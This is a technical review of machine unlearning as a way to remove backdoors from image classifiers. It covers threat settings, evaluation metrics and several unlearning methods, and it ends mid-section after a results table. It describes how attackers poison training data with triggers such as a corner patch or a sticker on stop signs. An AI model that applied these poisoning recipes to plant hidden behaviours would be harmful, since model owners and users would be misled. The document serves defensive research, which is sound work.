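# Machine unlearning for removing backdoors: how well it works, what data it needs and how fast it is compared with retraining

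## Backdoors, unlearning and what a defender has to work with

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine learning model during training. When the attacker adds a particular pattern, called the trigger, to an input, the model returns a wrong output of the attacker's choosing, called the target label. On inputs without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects. Machine unlearning methods remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Their appeal against backdoors is mostly that they could save time and computation. Deleting all the poisoned data and retraining from scratch produces a clean model, but the owner has to find that data first, and training a large network can take weeks on many processors.

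### How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker needs to change very little of the training data. CIFAR-10, a standard test bed for image classifiers, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour, 32 by 32 pixels and sorted into ten classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) took 500 of the training images, or 1%, and turned a patch in the bottom right corner white, covering 0.3% of the pixels. They labelled these images as class zero, whatever they showed, and then trained a network on all 50,000 in the usual way.

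Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average error over the whole training set. In 49,500 of the images, the object predicts the label. The 500 poisoned images show all sorts of objects but share the patch and the label class zero, so the network lowers its error by associating the patch with class zero. This association also affects images outside the training set, so the network classifies a new photograph of a horse with the white patch in its corner as class zero.

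The recipe comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a model or downloads one from a public repository. The attacker needs the model to be accurate enough on the customer's private validation set to be accepted, and to give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in ordinary digits, so that no ordinary image could set off the backdoor by accident. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and in some cases it was slightly lower. The trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the images that carried it.

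Their traffic sign detector is the better-known case. Three backdoored models classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs as speed limit signs when the stop signs had a sticker the size of a Post-it note. Their average accuracy on signs without stickers was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the model without a backdoor. But in the model whose sticker showed a bomb, accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a customer who checked each class separately could have noticed a problem, though not identified its cause.

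Ordinary test accuracy misses a backdoor because no image in the test set carries the trigger. A classifier could send every patched image to class zero and still get all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images right. Goel and colleagues measured 90.52% accuracy on ordinary images with the backdoor in place. Retraining without the poisoned images that the defender had found raised this by 0.75 points, averaged over trials in which the defender had found between a tenth of the poison and all of it. An owner has no version of the model without the backdoor to compare with, and a gap of that size would not stand out anyway. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, trained four kinds of network on clean CIFAR-10 data and got accuracies from 92.09% to 96.56%, a range several times larger than that gap.

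Adapting a model to a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor either, so removing one takes deliberate effort. Gu and colleagues took a detector with a backdoor for American traffic signs, kept its early layers and retrained the last three on clean Swedish signs. The new model was slightly more accurate on ordinary Swedish signs than a counterpart without the backdoor (74.9% against 72.7%), but with the trigger present its accuracy dropped to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the counterpart. Groups of neurons that fired only for the trigger in the American model also fired for it in the Swedish one.

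The white patch is easy to defend against, so removing its backdoor from a model trained on CIFAR-10 is only a first test of a method. Later attackers have spread a faint pattern over the whole image, varied the trigger from one image to the next, or poisoned only images that already belong to the target class, so that no label looks wrong. Some attackers control the training process and shape the weights as well as the data. Wu and colleagues found that most defences dealt easily with BadNets, but Blended, an old attack that mixes a trigger into the entire picture, still worked against most of them on all four datasets tested.

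### What unlearning means

Cao and Yang proposed machine unlearning in 2015, according to *Delta-Influence* (2024). Interest grew with data protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR, which give people a right to have their data erased. Deleting a record from a database doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it, so these laws created the technical problem of making the model behave as if it had never been trained on that record.

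A few symbols make the terms exact. Write D for the training set, P for the poisoned samples in it and A for the training procedure, so that A(D) is the model the owner now has. The samples that the owner hands to the unlearning method as poisoned are the forget set, F (Goel and colleagues call it the deletion set). Everything else, D − F, is the retain set. The identified fraction is the share of the poison that the owner has found:

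α = |F| / |P|

Suppose the owner of the CIFAR-10 model has found 100 of the 500 patched images. Then α is 0.2, the forget set has 100 images and the retain set has 49,900, of which 400 still carry the patch and the false label. A retain set is the rest of the training data, which nobody has verified. A clean set, by contrast, is a small collection of samples that the defender trusts, perhaps after checking each one by hand, and uses to repair or test the model. These samples need not come from D.

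The standard for any repair is the retrained reference, A(D − P), the model that the same procedure would have produced from the 49,500 honest images. Exact unlearning meets this standard by construction, because the forgotten data plays no part in producing the final weights. Its simplest form is retraining from scratch. Faster forms divide up the training beforehand so that a deletion requires redoing only part of it, but they don't help a defender who holds a finished model that another party trained in the ordinary way. Goel and colleagues add that these schemes quickly lose their advantage as the number of deletions grows.

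Approximate unlearning changes the old model's weights until it resembles the retrained one. A defender might train the model further on the retain set in the hope that the influence of the forget set fades, deliberately raise its error on the forget set, or shrink the weights that matter most to the forget set. For simple models, such as linear ones, some methods come with a proof of how close the result must be to the retrained model. For deep networks, most methods are heuristics, and the only way to know whether one has worked is to test the result. Nearly all the methods proposed for backdoors are approximate.

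### The privacy goal and the repair goal

Two groups of researchers use the same tools for different purposes. Privacy researchers want to remove the influence of particular data from a model. *Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), defines success as producing a model that is indistinguishable from A(D − F), the model trained without that data. The usual check is a membership inference attack, in which an examiner tries to guess from the model's error on a sample whether that sample was in the training set. After exact unlearning, the examiner can do no better than chance.

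Backdoor defence has a more practical aim. The defender wants a model that behaves like A(D − P), which means it classifies patched images of horses as horses and otherwise works as before. It doesn't matter whether an examiner could still tell that the 500 poisoned images were once in the training set, because they contain no private information.

Deletion aims for A(D − F), the model retrained without the forget set F, while repair aims for A(D − P), the model retrained without any of the poison P. If the owner has found all the poison, F and P are the same set, and retraining without it meets both goals. If the owner has found only part of it, A(D − F) still satisfies a deletion request, but its training data includes the remaining poison, which can plant the backdoor again. Goel and colleagues therefore give the repair problem its own name, "corrective unlearning". In their account, privacy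 is a computational problem, because the right answer is known and the aim is to reach it with less computation. Repair with an incomplete forget set is also a statistical problem, because the defender must infer from a few bad samples what was wrong with the others.

The goals also differ in what should happen to the forgotten samples. Removing correct but private data usually lowers accuracy a little, which privacy researchers accept, whereas removing poison should raise accuracy on the affected inputs. Some privacy methods push the model towards random answers on the forget set. Goel and colleagues found that one of these, which imitates an untrained network on those samples, did badly as a repair, because an image of a horse with the trigger patch is still misclassified if it gets a random label. A defender who checks only how often the trigger produces the target label would miss this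 failure, so the measures of success must also include how often the model predicts the true label.

Backdoors can also be used to check whether data has been unlearned. Li and colleagues describe a scheme by Sommer and others in which people plant a backdoor in the data they contribute. If they later ask for deletion and the backdoor still works, they have evidence that the company did not comply. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, similarly use poisoned data to test unlearning in general. They argue that a model can pass a membership test and still keep traces of the data, and that poison makes such traces easier to see because its effects are known in advance. This is a good reason to distrust a privacy test as evidence that a backdoor is gone.

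### Four situations

How much a defender can do depends on what they have, and papers make quite different assumptions about this. A success rate means little without those assumptions. The table shows the main cases for the CIFAR-10 example. In every case, the defender also has the model and can change its weights.

| What the defender has found or holds | Training set | Forget set | Clean set |
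|---|---|---|---|
| Every poisoned sample | all 50,000 images | all 500 patched images | not needed, as the other 49,500 are clean |
| Some poisoned samples | all 50,000 images | for example, 100 of the 500 | none assumed |
| A few trusted samples | none | none | from four images to about 2,500 |
| Only the model | none | none | none |

An owner might have **every poisoned sample** if a tip-off exposed the one supplier from whom all the bad data came. Pawelczyk and colleagues assume this when they give all the poison to eight unlearning methods, and so does *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation framework for unlearning that includes tests on backdoors and false labels. The assumption is generous, but it isolates whether a method can remove the influence of data it has been given in full. Retraining without those samples would certainly work here, so unlearning is only worth using if it is faster.

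**Some poisoned samples.** *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) treats it as the realistic case that the defender has identified only some of the poisoned samples, so the rest remain in the retain set. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also treats the task as harder when a smaller fraction has been identified. Goel and colleagues assume that the forget set is a random sample of the poison, as it would be if the owner inspected a random portion of the training data. Under that assumption, an inspector who made no mistakes would have to check about 10,000 of the 50,000 images to find 100 of the 500 patched ones, and about 40,000 to find 400.

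Inspectors and detection programs make mistakes, so a forget set may also contain clean images. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* leaves that problem to later work. It is hard to avoid for a defender who has the whole training set but no flagged samples. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) addresses this case with HARVEY, a method that trains a model to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible while unlearning the clean samples, then sorts the training set by how well that model fits each sample. The split stabilizes after about ten rounds, but some clean samples still look poisoned.

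Someone who downloads a model may never see its training data. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing* (Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the realistic case, and notes that even an owner who has the data may find it too large to filter. The defender in that paper has only new images of the same kind as the training data, and the paper reports that as few as four can be enough for its method. The fine-tuning defences in *BackdoorBench* are given a clean set equal to 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) uses a short round of training on unseen clean images against triggers that cover the entire picture, where there is no compact patch to reconstruct and cut out.

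This defender's options depend heavily on whether they know the trigger. If they do, they can stamp the white patch on clean images to make triggered samples with known true labels, without finding any of the attacker's own. Otherwise, they have to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour or do without it. Hsieh and colleagues test their method with and without knowledge of the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) includes a setting in which the defender receives a small forget set containing the true trigger, assuming that someone has already identified the attack.

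**Only the model.** A defender with no data can examine only the model's weights. Few methods attempt this. Among the repair methods that Wu and colleagues list, CLP is the only one that takes just the backdoored model as input. It computes a score for each neuron from its weights and removes the neurons that look suspicious. Without test images, the defender also can't measure whether the backdoor is gone or how much ordinary accuracy was lost. The published results for such methods come from researchers who had test images and knew the trigger.

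## Measuring backdoor removal and damage to the model

A repair can fail by leaving the trigger working or by making the model worse at its ordinary task. Researchers can test for both because they planted the backdoor themselves and know the trigger. They run the repaired model on ordinary test images and on the same images with the trigger added, then count how often it gets the ordinary images right and how often the trigger still works.

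### Three rates from one test set

Write f for the model, t for the target label, x for a test image with true label y, and x′ for the same image with the trigger. Then:

Clean accuracy = (images with f(x) = y) / (all test images)

Attack success rate = (images with y ≠ t and f(x′) = t) / (images with y ≠ t)

Corrected accuracy = (images with y ≠ t and f(x′) = y) / (images with y ≠ t)

The condition y ≠ t leaves out images that truly belong to the target class. In the white-patch example the target is class zero, which in CIFAR-10 is aeroplanes. If the model labels a patched aeroplane as an aeroplane, it is correct, and the patch may not have affected the answer. If such answers counted as successful attacks, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an attack success rate of 10%, because aeroplanes make up 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. It could score lower only by misclassifying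 aeroplanes.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 test images, 100 from each class. The researcher stamps the patch on the 900 that aren't aeroplanes, and the backdoored model labels all of them as aeroplanes. Two unlearning methods each bring this down to 45 images, an attack success rate of 5%, but the resulting models differ in how they label the other 855.

| Label after unlearning | Method A | Method B |
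|---|---|---|
| Target label | 45 (5%) | 45 (5%) |
| True label | 810 (90%) | 450 (50%) |
| Another wrong label | 45 (5%) | 405 (45%) |

Methods A and B have the same attack success rate, but A's model classifies nine in ten triggered images correctly and B's only half, because Method B has often replaced one wrong answer with another.

Both rates have to use the same 900 images, which leave out the aeroplanes. If the 100 aeroplanes were included and A's model got them all right, each would count as both a successful attack and a correct answer. Attack success would be 145 out of 1,000 and corrected accuracy 910 out of 1,000, a total of 105.5%. Wu and colleagues, who call corrected accuracy "robust accuracy", state that the two rates never add up to more than 100%, but this is guaranteed only if the target class is left out. Goel and colleagues define corrected accuracy over all inputs that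 carry the trigger, so a fully backdoored model with ten equally sized classes starts at about 10% instead of zero.

Subtracting both rates from 100% gives the share of triggered images that were given neither the target label nor the true one, or 5% for A and 45% for B. In their 2024 benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that this share was smallest overall on CIFAR-10, followed by the traffic sign dataset GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. These have 10, 43, 100 and 200 classes, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the true label is harder to recover when there are more classes. Ordinary error must account for some of the share, since their standard network classified only 58% of Tiny ImageNet's test images correctly even without a backdoor. But it can't account for all of it, because the same network was more accurate on GTSRB (98%) than on CIFAR-10 (94%), yet the share was larger on GTSRB.

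With only two classes, the gap disappears because an image that no longer gets the wrong label must get the right one. Goel and colleagues saw this benefit on a two-class medical dataset, where Scrub, a method that pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set, did much better than on CIFAR-10. All three rates need other definitions for a language model because its output is free text.

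### The trade-off curve and where to stop

Unlearning methods generally have a setting for their strength, such as the number of training steps, the step size or the number of neurons to remove. Plotting attack success against clean accuracy for each setting gives a trade-off curve. At low strength, the model barely changes and the trigger still works. As strength increases, attack success falls, often with little loss of clean accuracy at first, because classifying ordinary images may not depend much on the weights that link the trigger to the target label. Beyond some point, the method also changes weights needed to classify ordinary images, and clean accuracy drops.

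A low attack success rate isn't evidence of a repair if the model is badly damaged. A model that answers "horse" to every image has an attack success rate of 0% and a clean accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found a similar case in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences with new experiments. With 0.5% of the CIFAR-100 training data poisoned, a defence called AIBD reduced average attack success to 0.0% but left the model with a clean accuracy of 3.5%. Readers need both numbers to distinguish repair from damage, but many papers don't give both. About 65% of the defences published at AI conferences were reported with an attack success rate, but only 48% with clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%.

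Results also vary widely between methods. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested several defences on CIFAR-10 against LF, an attack whose faint trigger covers the whole image.

| Defence | How it works | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.01% | 99.06% |
| Fine-pruning | removes neurons that clean images leave inactive, then trains further | 92.05% | 21.32% |
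| I-BAU | finds input changes that cause errors and trains the model to resist them | 88.92% | 11.99% |
| FT-SAM | trains further on clean images while disturbing the weights | 91.07% | 3.81% |
| ABL | flags the training samples that the model learns fastest and unlearns them | 71.68% | 0.86% |

FT-SAM, Zhu and colleagues' own method, beat I-BAU on both measures. Fine-pruning and ABL are harder to rank, because fine-pruning kept clean accuracy high but the trigger still worked on one image in five, while ABL almost completely removed the backdoor but lost 21 points of clean accuracy. A fairer comparison would plot each method's full curve of attack success against clean accuracy, or compare attack success at the same clean accuracy.

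A researcher who knows the trigger can use the curve to choose the best setting. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), for example, reports results from the setting with the best combined score for attack success and clean accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, and choosing the setting with the highest clean accuracy could leave the backdoor almost intact, because the backdoored model already has high clean accuracy.

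A defender who has a forget set can choose an unlearning setting without measuring attack success. Goel and colleagues (2024) score each setting by averaging the model's accuracy on a validation set and the share of forget-set images whose predicted label changes. Suppose a weak setting gives 90% accuracy and changes 20% of the labels, a medium one gives 86% and 95%, and a strong one gives 60% and 100%. The scores are 55, 90.5 and 80, so the defender picks the medium setting.

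The rule has two weaknesses. It rewards any changed label, even an incorrect one, so Method B in the earlier example could score as well as Method A. It also gives accuracy and label changes equal weight, so a method can lose a lot of accuracy and still score well if it changes enough labels. Under this rule, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, lost 8.94 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Schoepf and Foster's *Potion* also sets its strength from the model's behaviour on the forget set.

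A defender with only clean data has even less information for choosing the strength of a defence. One option is to set a maximum accuracy loss in advance, say two points, and increase the strength until the loss reaches that limit. This limits the damage but does not ensure that the backdoor is gone. Abad and colleagues found that most defences came with settings chosen by experiment and no clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar case. Their own tests used the default settings from each method's published code, which they acknowledge probably understates what several methods can do.

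*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) measures how much clean accuracy is lost when a defender doesn't know the trigger. It tests Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which switches off the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances, up to some threshold. The version in *BackdoorBench* sets that threshold using attack success on the test set. On models that had never been properly poisoned, where any lost accuracy must come from the defence itself, this version reduced clean accuracy by 2.49 points on average. With a threshold rule that never used attack success, the loss was 6.44 points. Published results for methods tuned on attack success are therefore closer to a best case than to what a defender should expect.

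### The defence effectiveness rating

To rank defences, researchers often combine the two changes into one number. Wu and colleagues credit Zhu and colleagues with the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔCA) + 1] / 2

ΔASR is the fall in attack success and ΔCA the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to zero without lowering clean accuracy scores 1. A defence that changes neither rate scores 0.5, as Neural Cleanse did against LF, so a rating of 0.6 is a weak result.

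The formula gives the following for two of the defences in the table:

Fine-pruning: (0.7774 − 0.0096 + 1) / 2 = 0.884

ABL: (0.9820 − 0.2133 + 1) / 2 = 0.884

The ratings are the same to three decimal places, but the models behave very differently. On a test set the size of CIFAR-10's, fine-pruning leaves about 1,900 of the 9,000 triggered images classified as the target label, while ABL adds about 2,100 errors on the 10,000 ordinary images. The rating gives a point of attack success and a point of clean accuracy the same weight in every application, but which model is worse depends on how often someone presents the trigger and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Fine-pruning would be better for a photo archive that is rarely attacked, but for a face-recognition lock the leftover backdoor could matter more.

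The formula doesn't include corrected accuracy, so methods A and B from the earlier example would both be rated (0.95 + 1) / 2 = 0.975 if they left clean accuracy unchanged. Wu and colleagues therefore added a robust improvement rate, which has the same form but uses the rise in corrected accuracy instead of the fall in attack success. On this measure, A would score 0.95 and B would score 0.75.

The max(0, ΔCA) term also counts any gain in clean accuracy as zero, and some of these gains are artefacts of how the backdoored models were trained. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), which introduced a defence called TSBD, reported an average clean accuracy of 91.34% before the repair and 91.70% after it. Xu and colleagues traced gains like this to the training settings in *BackdoorBench*. Training normally makes smaller adjustments to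 the weights towards the end, which raises accuracy. For three of the attacks, including WaNet, the settings schedule the first reduction in adjustment size for epoch 100 of a 100-epoch run, so it never happens. These models therefore start with lower accuracy than they should, and further training during the defence raises it whether or not it removes the backdoor.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this with what they call a never-poisoned twin, a model trained with the same recipe and random seed but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to install the backdoor. On the WaNet twin, three defences based on further training raised clean accuracy by 1.84 points on average. When they corrected the training schedule and changed nothing else, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. TSBD raised its twin's accuracy by 1.11 points under the original schedule and lowered it by 2.59 points under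 the corrected one. The problem affects comparisons between attacks, averages over attacks and claims that a defence improves accuracy. Rankings within a single attack are largely unaffected, because all the defences start from the same model.

The twins also show that much of the accuracy cost has nothing to do with a backdoor. On twins for the BadNets attack with the normal schedule, ordinary fine-tuning cost 0.13 points and I-BAU 5.70, even though there was no backdoor to remove. A defender who only suspects a backdoor, with probability p, should expect a cost of:

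(1 − p) × cost on a clean model + p × cost on a poisoned model

I-BAU lowered the accuracy of the poisoned BadNets models by 3.85 points. At p = 0.1, the expected loss is about 5.5 points, compared with about 0.2 for fine-tuning. Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper about a defence should report how it affects a model without a backdoor. Most of the papers they reviewed didn't discuss this.

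### The gap to the retrained reference

The backdoored model is a convenient baseline but not the target. For any measure m, the distance from the target is:

gap = m(unlearned model) − m(retrained reference)

A gap of zero means that the unlearned model scores the same on that measure as a model trained without the poison. *MUBox* keeps the sign of the gap when it compares accuracy on the forget set, because the sign shows which model scored higher.

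In Goel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, retraining raised clean accuracy by an average of 0.75 points. That average can serve as the reference because clean accuracy hardly depended on how much of the poison had been found. Further training on the retain set raised clean accuracy by 0.97 points, 0.22 more than retraining, while SSD ended 9.69 points below retraining. The method that imitates an untrained network on the forget set ended only 0.46 points below retraining but restored true labels poorly, so a small gap on one measure isn't enough to show that a method works.

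*MUBox* reports a more extreme case, from a test in which the methods had to forget an entire class. The retrained model and the model produced by a method called L-CODEC both got 0% of that class right, so the gap between them was zero. But L-CODEC's accuracy on the ordinary test set had fallen to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Comparing weights directly doesn't help either. In another test, two unlearned models were equally far from the retrained one in weight space, but their test accuracies were 91.48% and 82.37%.

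The retrained reference also shows what attack success rate to aim for, which is above zero because even a clean model mistakenly gives some images the target label. For example, a CIFAR-10 model that gets 6.35% of images wrong, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would give the target label to about 0.7% of the images from other classes. A trigger that obscures part of the picture can raise this rate. The twins that Xu and colleagues used as clean models on CIFAR-10 had attack success rates from 0.6% to 4.5%. The true upper end may be higher, since the researchers rejected any twin above 5%.

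An unlearned model with an attack success rate of 0.0% is therefore below the reference rate, and the most likely reasons are bad. The model may have learned to avoid the target label, and so misclassify real aeroplanes too. In CIFAR-10 this could lower clean accuracy by up to ten points, all in one class, which measuring accuracy for each class would reveal. Or the method may have damaged the whole model. In Zhu and colleagues' tests against BadNets, ABL reduced attack success to 0.00%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.82% to 80.10%. FT-SAM left attack success at 1.63% and clean accuracy at 92.21%, so ABL's lower attack success rate is no reason to prefer it.

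Normally only a researcher can measure these gaps, because training the reference model requires knowing every poisoned example. Goel and colleagues use the reference model to find the smallest fraction of the poison that must be identified for a method's corrected accuracy to reach, say, 0.9 times the reference model's. If the retrained reference model predicts the true label on 90% of triggered images, the method has to reach 81%.

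A model that behaves like the reference may still contain traces of the poison. In *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, Seo, Kim and Han (2024) matched the forget-set accuracy of full retraining by adjusting only a network's last layer. Some researchers therefore also compare internal representations or look for traces of random noise planted in the training data.

### Averages, worst cases and random seeds

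A method's average over many attacks can differ greatly from its results on individual attacks. Zhu and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, and attack success afterwards averaged 38.81%. Individual results ranged from 1.16% to 93.89%, so fine-tuning nearly eliminated some backdoors but had little effect on others.

Methods with similar averages can also fail in different ways. ABL averaged 23.37% in these tests and NAD, which trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, averaged 23.69%. ABL brought seven of the ten attacks below 1% but left two above 90%. NAD brought only one below 1%, and its worst result was 75.47%. The average was a fair summary for FT-SAM, which averaged 2.47% with a worst result of 4.91%.

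The average is the right figure if the tested attacks are a fair sample of those a defender will meet, but nobody knows whether they are. An attacker who knows the defence will choose an attack that gets past it, so only the worst case matters against such an attacker. Even a paper's worst case covers only the attacks its authors tried, and Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the defences had been tested against an attacker who adapts to them.

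It is also hard to predict which backdoors will be difficult to remove. In Abad and colleagues' tests, one defence failed against BadNets, the simplest attack, leaving an attack success rate of 93.8%. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that as the share of poisoned data grew, attack success after fine-tuning first rose and then fell sharply. They attribute the fall to heavily poisoned models fitting clean images less well, so that training on clean images changes their weights more. For one attack, the backdoored model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but only 92% when 10% was. Tests that use only the highest poisoning rate could therefore miss the rate at which the backdoor is hardest to remove.

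Results also vary with the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most methods, but attack success fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. The finite size of the test set adds much less variation. With 900 triggered images and a true attack success rate of 5%, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.

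A mean over seeds can mislead when some runs succeed and others fail. If a method leaves attack success at 0% in nine runs and 90% in the tenth, the mean is 9%, which describes none of them. Xu and colleagues therefore also count the runs in which attack success ends at or below 5%. Fine-tuning against BadNets met this threshold in all 11 runs with *BackdoorBench*'s set-up, but in one of eight with Xu and colleagues' own set-up, which used a different network and half as much poison.

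Retrained models also differ from one another, so a gap between an unlearned model and the retrained reference means little if it is smaller than the usual difference between two retrained models. Measuring that difference requires several retrained references. Goel and colleagues used three seeds for each result, and Xu and colleagues used up to 11. Even 11 can be too few for a precise estimate. ANP's average drop on clean models was 2.49 points, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 4.60, while fine-tuning's was 0.13 points, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.21.

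## Unlearning when every poisoned sample is known

When every poisoned sample is known, the defender can put those samples in a forget set and the remaining clean data in a retain set. An unlearning method then only has to approximate retraining on the retain set, with far less computation. Most methods for this case come from privacy research. They differ in which of the two sets they train on, how many layers they change and what output they train the model to give on the forget set.

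### What each update does to the trigger

The model's weights are θ, and their values in the backdoored model are θ₀. For one sample, the loss ℓ is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the sample's label. L_F and L_R are the average losses on the forget set and the retain set. The gradient ∇ points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Ordinary training subtracts η times the gradient from the weights, where η is the step size.

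A toy classifier helps to show which updates can reach a backdoor. Suppose its score for "aeroplane" is:

s = b + a·A + h·H + c·C

A, H and C are 1 if the image contains an aeroplane, a horse or the white patch respectively, and 0 otherwise. A higher score makes the label more probable. Training on the poisoned images has made c large, and the backdoor consists entirely of that weight. A real network spreads the association over many weights, so this toy model is only a rough guide.

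**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η∇L_F(θ)

An early version saved the updates from the original training and undid those that involved the forget set, but *MUBox* measured 428 GB of extra storage for this on CIFAR-10. The usual version computes new gradients from the finished model. For a patched horse image falsely labelled "aeroplane", one step lowers b, h and c by η(1 − p) each. Lowering c weakens the backdoor, but b is part of the score for every image, so the score for real aeroplanes falls too.

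The steps also get larger as the method succeeds, because the factor 1 − p rises from 0.01 when p is 0.99 to 0.99 when p is 0.01. The loss has no maximum, so ascent doesn't stop when the trigger stops working. If it continues, c becomes negative, and the patch makes the model misclassify real aeroplanes. When Seo and colleagues used ascent to forget a whole class, the model changed suddenly and got worse with more steps, so the result depended on stopping at the right time. Ascent also never uses the true label, so a patched horse is classified as a horse again only if the network's other features already favour that answer.

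**NegGrad+** combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set:

minimise β·L_R(θ) − (1 − β)·L_F(θ)

In the toy classifier, training on clean aeroplane images raises b again, but no clean image contains the patch, so nothing restores c. This is the main reason to combine the two terms. Choosing β is difficult. If it is too high, the method is little more than fine-tuning. If it is too low, the ascent term, which is still unbounded, can ruin the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues used 0.999, which, with 750 poisoned images out of 50,000, gives each poisoned image about a fifteenth of the weight of a clean one.

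**Fine-tuning** uses only the retain set:

θ ← θ − η∇L_R(θ)

Training a little more on the retained images is meant to reach the best weights without the forget set, which should be close to the current ones when that set is a tiny part of the data. In the toy model, this training never changes the backdoor, because C is 0 in every retained image and the gradient for c is therefore zero. In a simple linear classifier, the weights on the single-pixel trigger that Gu and colleagues used on MNIST would also get no gradient, because that pixel is dark in every ordinary digit. Only weight decay, a routine shrinking of all weights during training, would reduce them. With Pawelczyk and colleagues' fine-tuning settings, 10,000 steps would shrink them by about 5%.

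A deep network uses many of the same weights for clean and triggered images, so fine-tuning on clean images can also disturb a backdoor. The effect may be small, though, because a model that already fits its training data has small gradients. Noisy gradient descent adds random noise to each step, which also changes weights that clean images don't affect, but the noise can lower accuracy.

**EU-k and CF-k** change only the last k layers. Split the weights into the early layers φ and the last layers ψ. Both methods keep φ at its old value φ₀ and train ψ on the retain set:

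minimise L_R(φ₀, ψ) over ψ

EU-k starts ψ from random values, so it deletes the backdoor if the backdoor is entirely in the last k layers. But the early layers may have learned to represent a patched horse much like an aeroplane, as if the patch set A to 1 in the toy classifier. New final layers that recognise aeroplanes would then give patched horses the same label. Gu and colleagues' traffic sign backdoor partly survived when they retrained the last three layers on clean signs. CF-k starts ψ from its old values, so it has the same weakness as fine-tuning and can change fewer weights.

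**Bad Teacher** is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher. It uses the backdoored model as the teacher on the retain set and an untrained network as the teacher on the forget set. Its objective can be written as:

minimise avg_R KL(p_old ‖ p_θ) + avg_F KL(p_random ‖ p_θ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. An untrained network typically spreads its probability fairly evenly over the labels, so a model trained to match it gives a patched horse roughly 10% for each of the ten classes. Unlike gradient ascent, this training has a definite end point, but Goel and colleagues found that near-random answers are the wrong goal for a repair.

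A model can become much less confident in a label and still predict it. In a *MUBox* test on ordinary images from one class, Bad Teacher lowered the model's confidence so much that a confidence-based membership test classed all the forgotten images as unseen, but the model still gave almost all of them their old label. Attack success depends only on the most probable label, so a backdoor could in principle survive a similar drop in confidence.

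**SCRUB** also uses distillation, but with the backdoored model as the only teacher:

minimise avg_R [KL(p_old ‖ p_θ) + ℓ] − avg_F KL(p_old ‖ p_θ)

The student starts as a copy of the teacher. SCRUB alternates between passes over the forget set, which push the student's outputs away from the teacher's, and passes over the retain set, which pull them back and keep the predicted labels correct. If the teacher is almost certain that a patched horse is an aeroplane, KL(p_old ‖ p_θ) is nearly equal to −log p, the ordinary loss. The forget pass is then close to gradient ascent and, like it, maximises a loss that has no upper bound. The forget pass also starts slowly, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero while the student still equals the teacher. How much of the backdoor SCRUB removes therefore depends on the number of passes and the balance between forget and retain passes.

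### Two tests on image backdoors

Seo and colleagues (2024) compared most of these methods on a backdoored ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They gave all the poisoned images to each method that used a forget set, but limited the retained data to a random sample the same size as the forget set. The results are averages over five target labels. They don't report what share of the training data carried the trigger.

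| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Dimensional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 91.00% | 99.52% | 0.54 |
| Retrained | 92.35% | 7.41% | 0.97 |
| MUDA | 91.21% | 8.29% | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.96% | 11.53% | 0.91 |
| Gradient ascent | 89.59% | 12.08% | 0.93 |
| Ascent alternating with fine-tuning | 90.71% | 24.49% | 0.89 |
| SCRUB | 87.79% | 57.86% | 0.66 |
| EU-k | 80.69% | 58.39% | 0.94 |
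| CF-k | 90.10% | 72.36% | 0.72 |
| Fisher forgetting | 84.91% | 99.46% | 0.41 |

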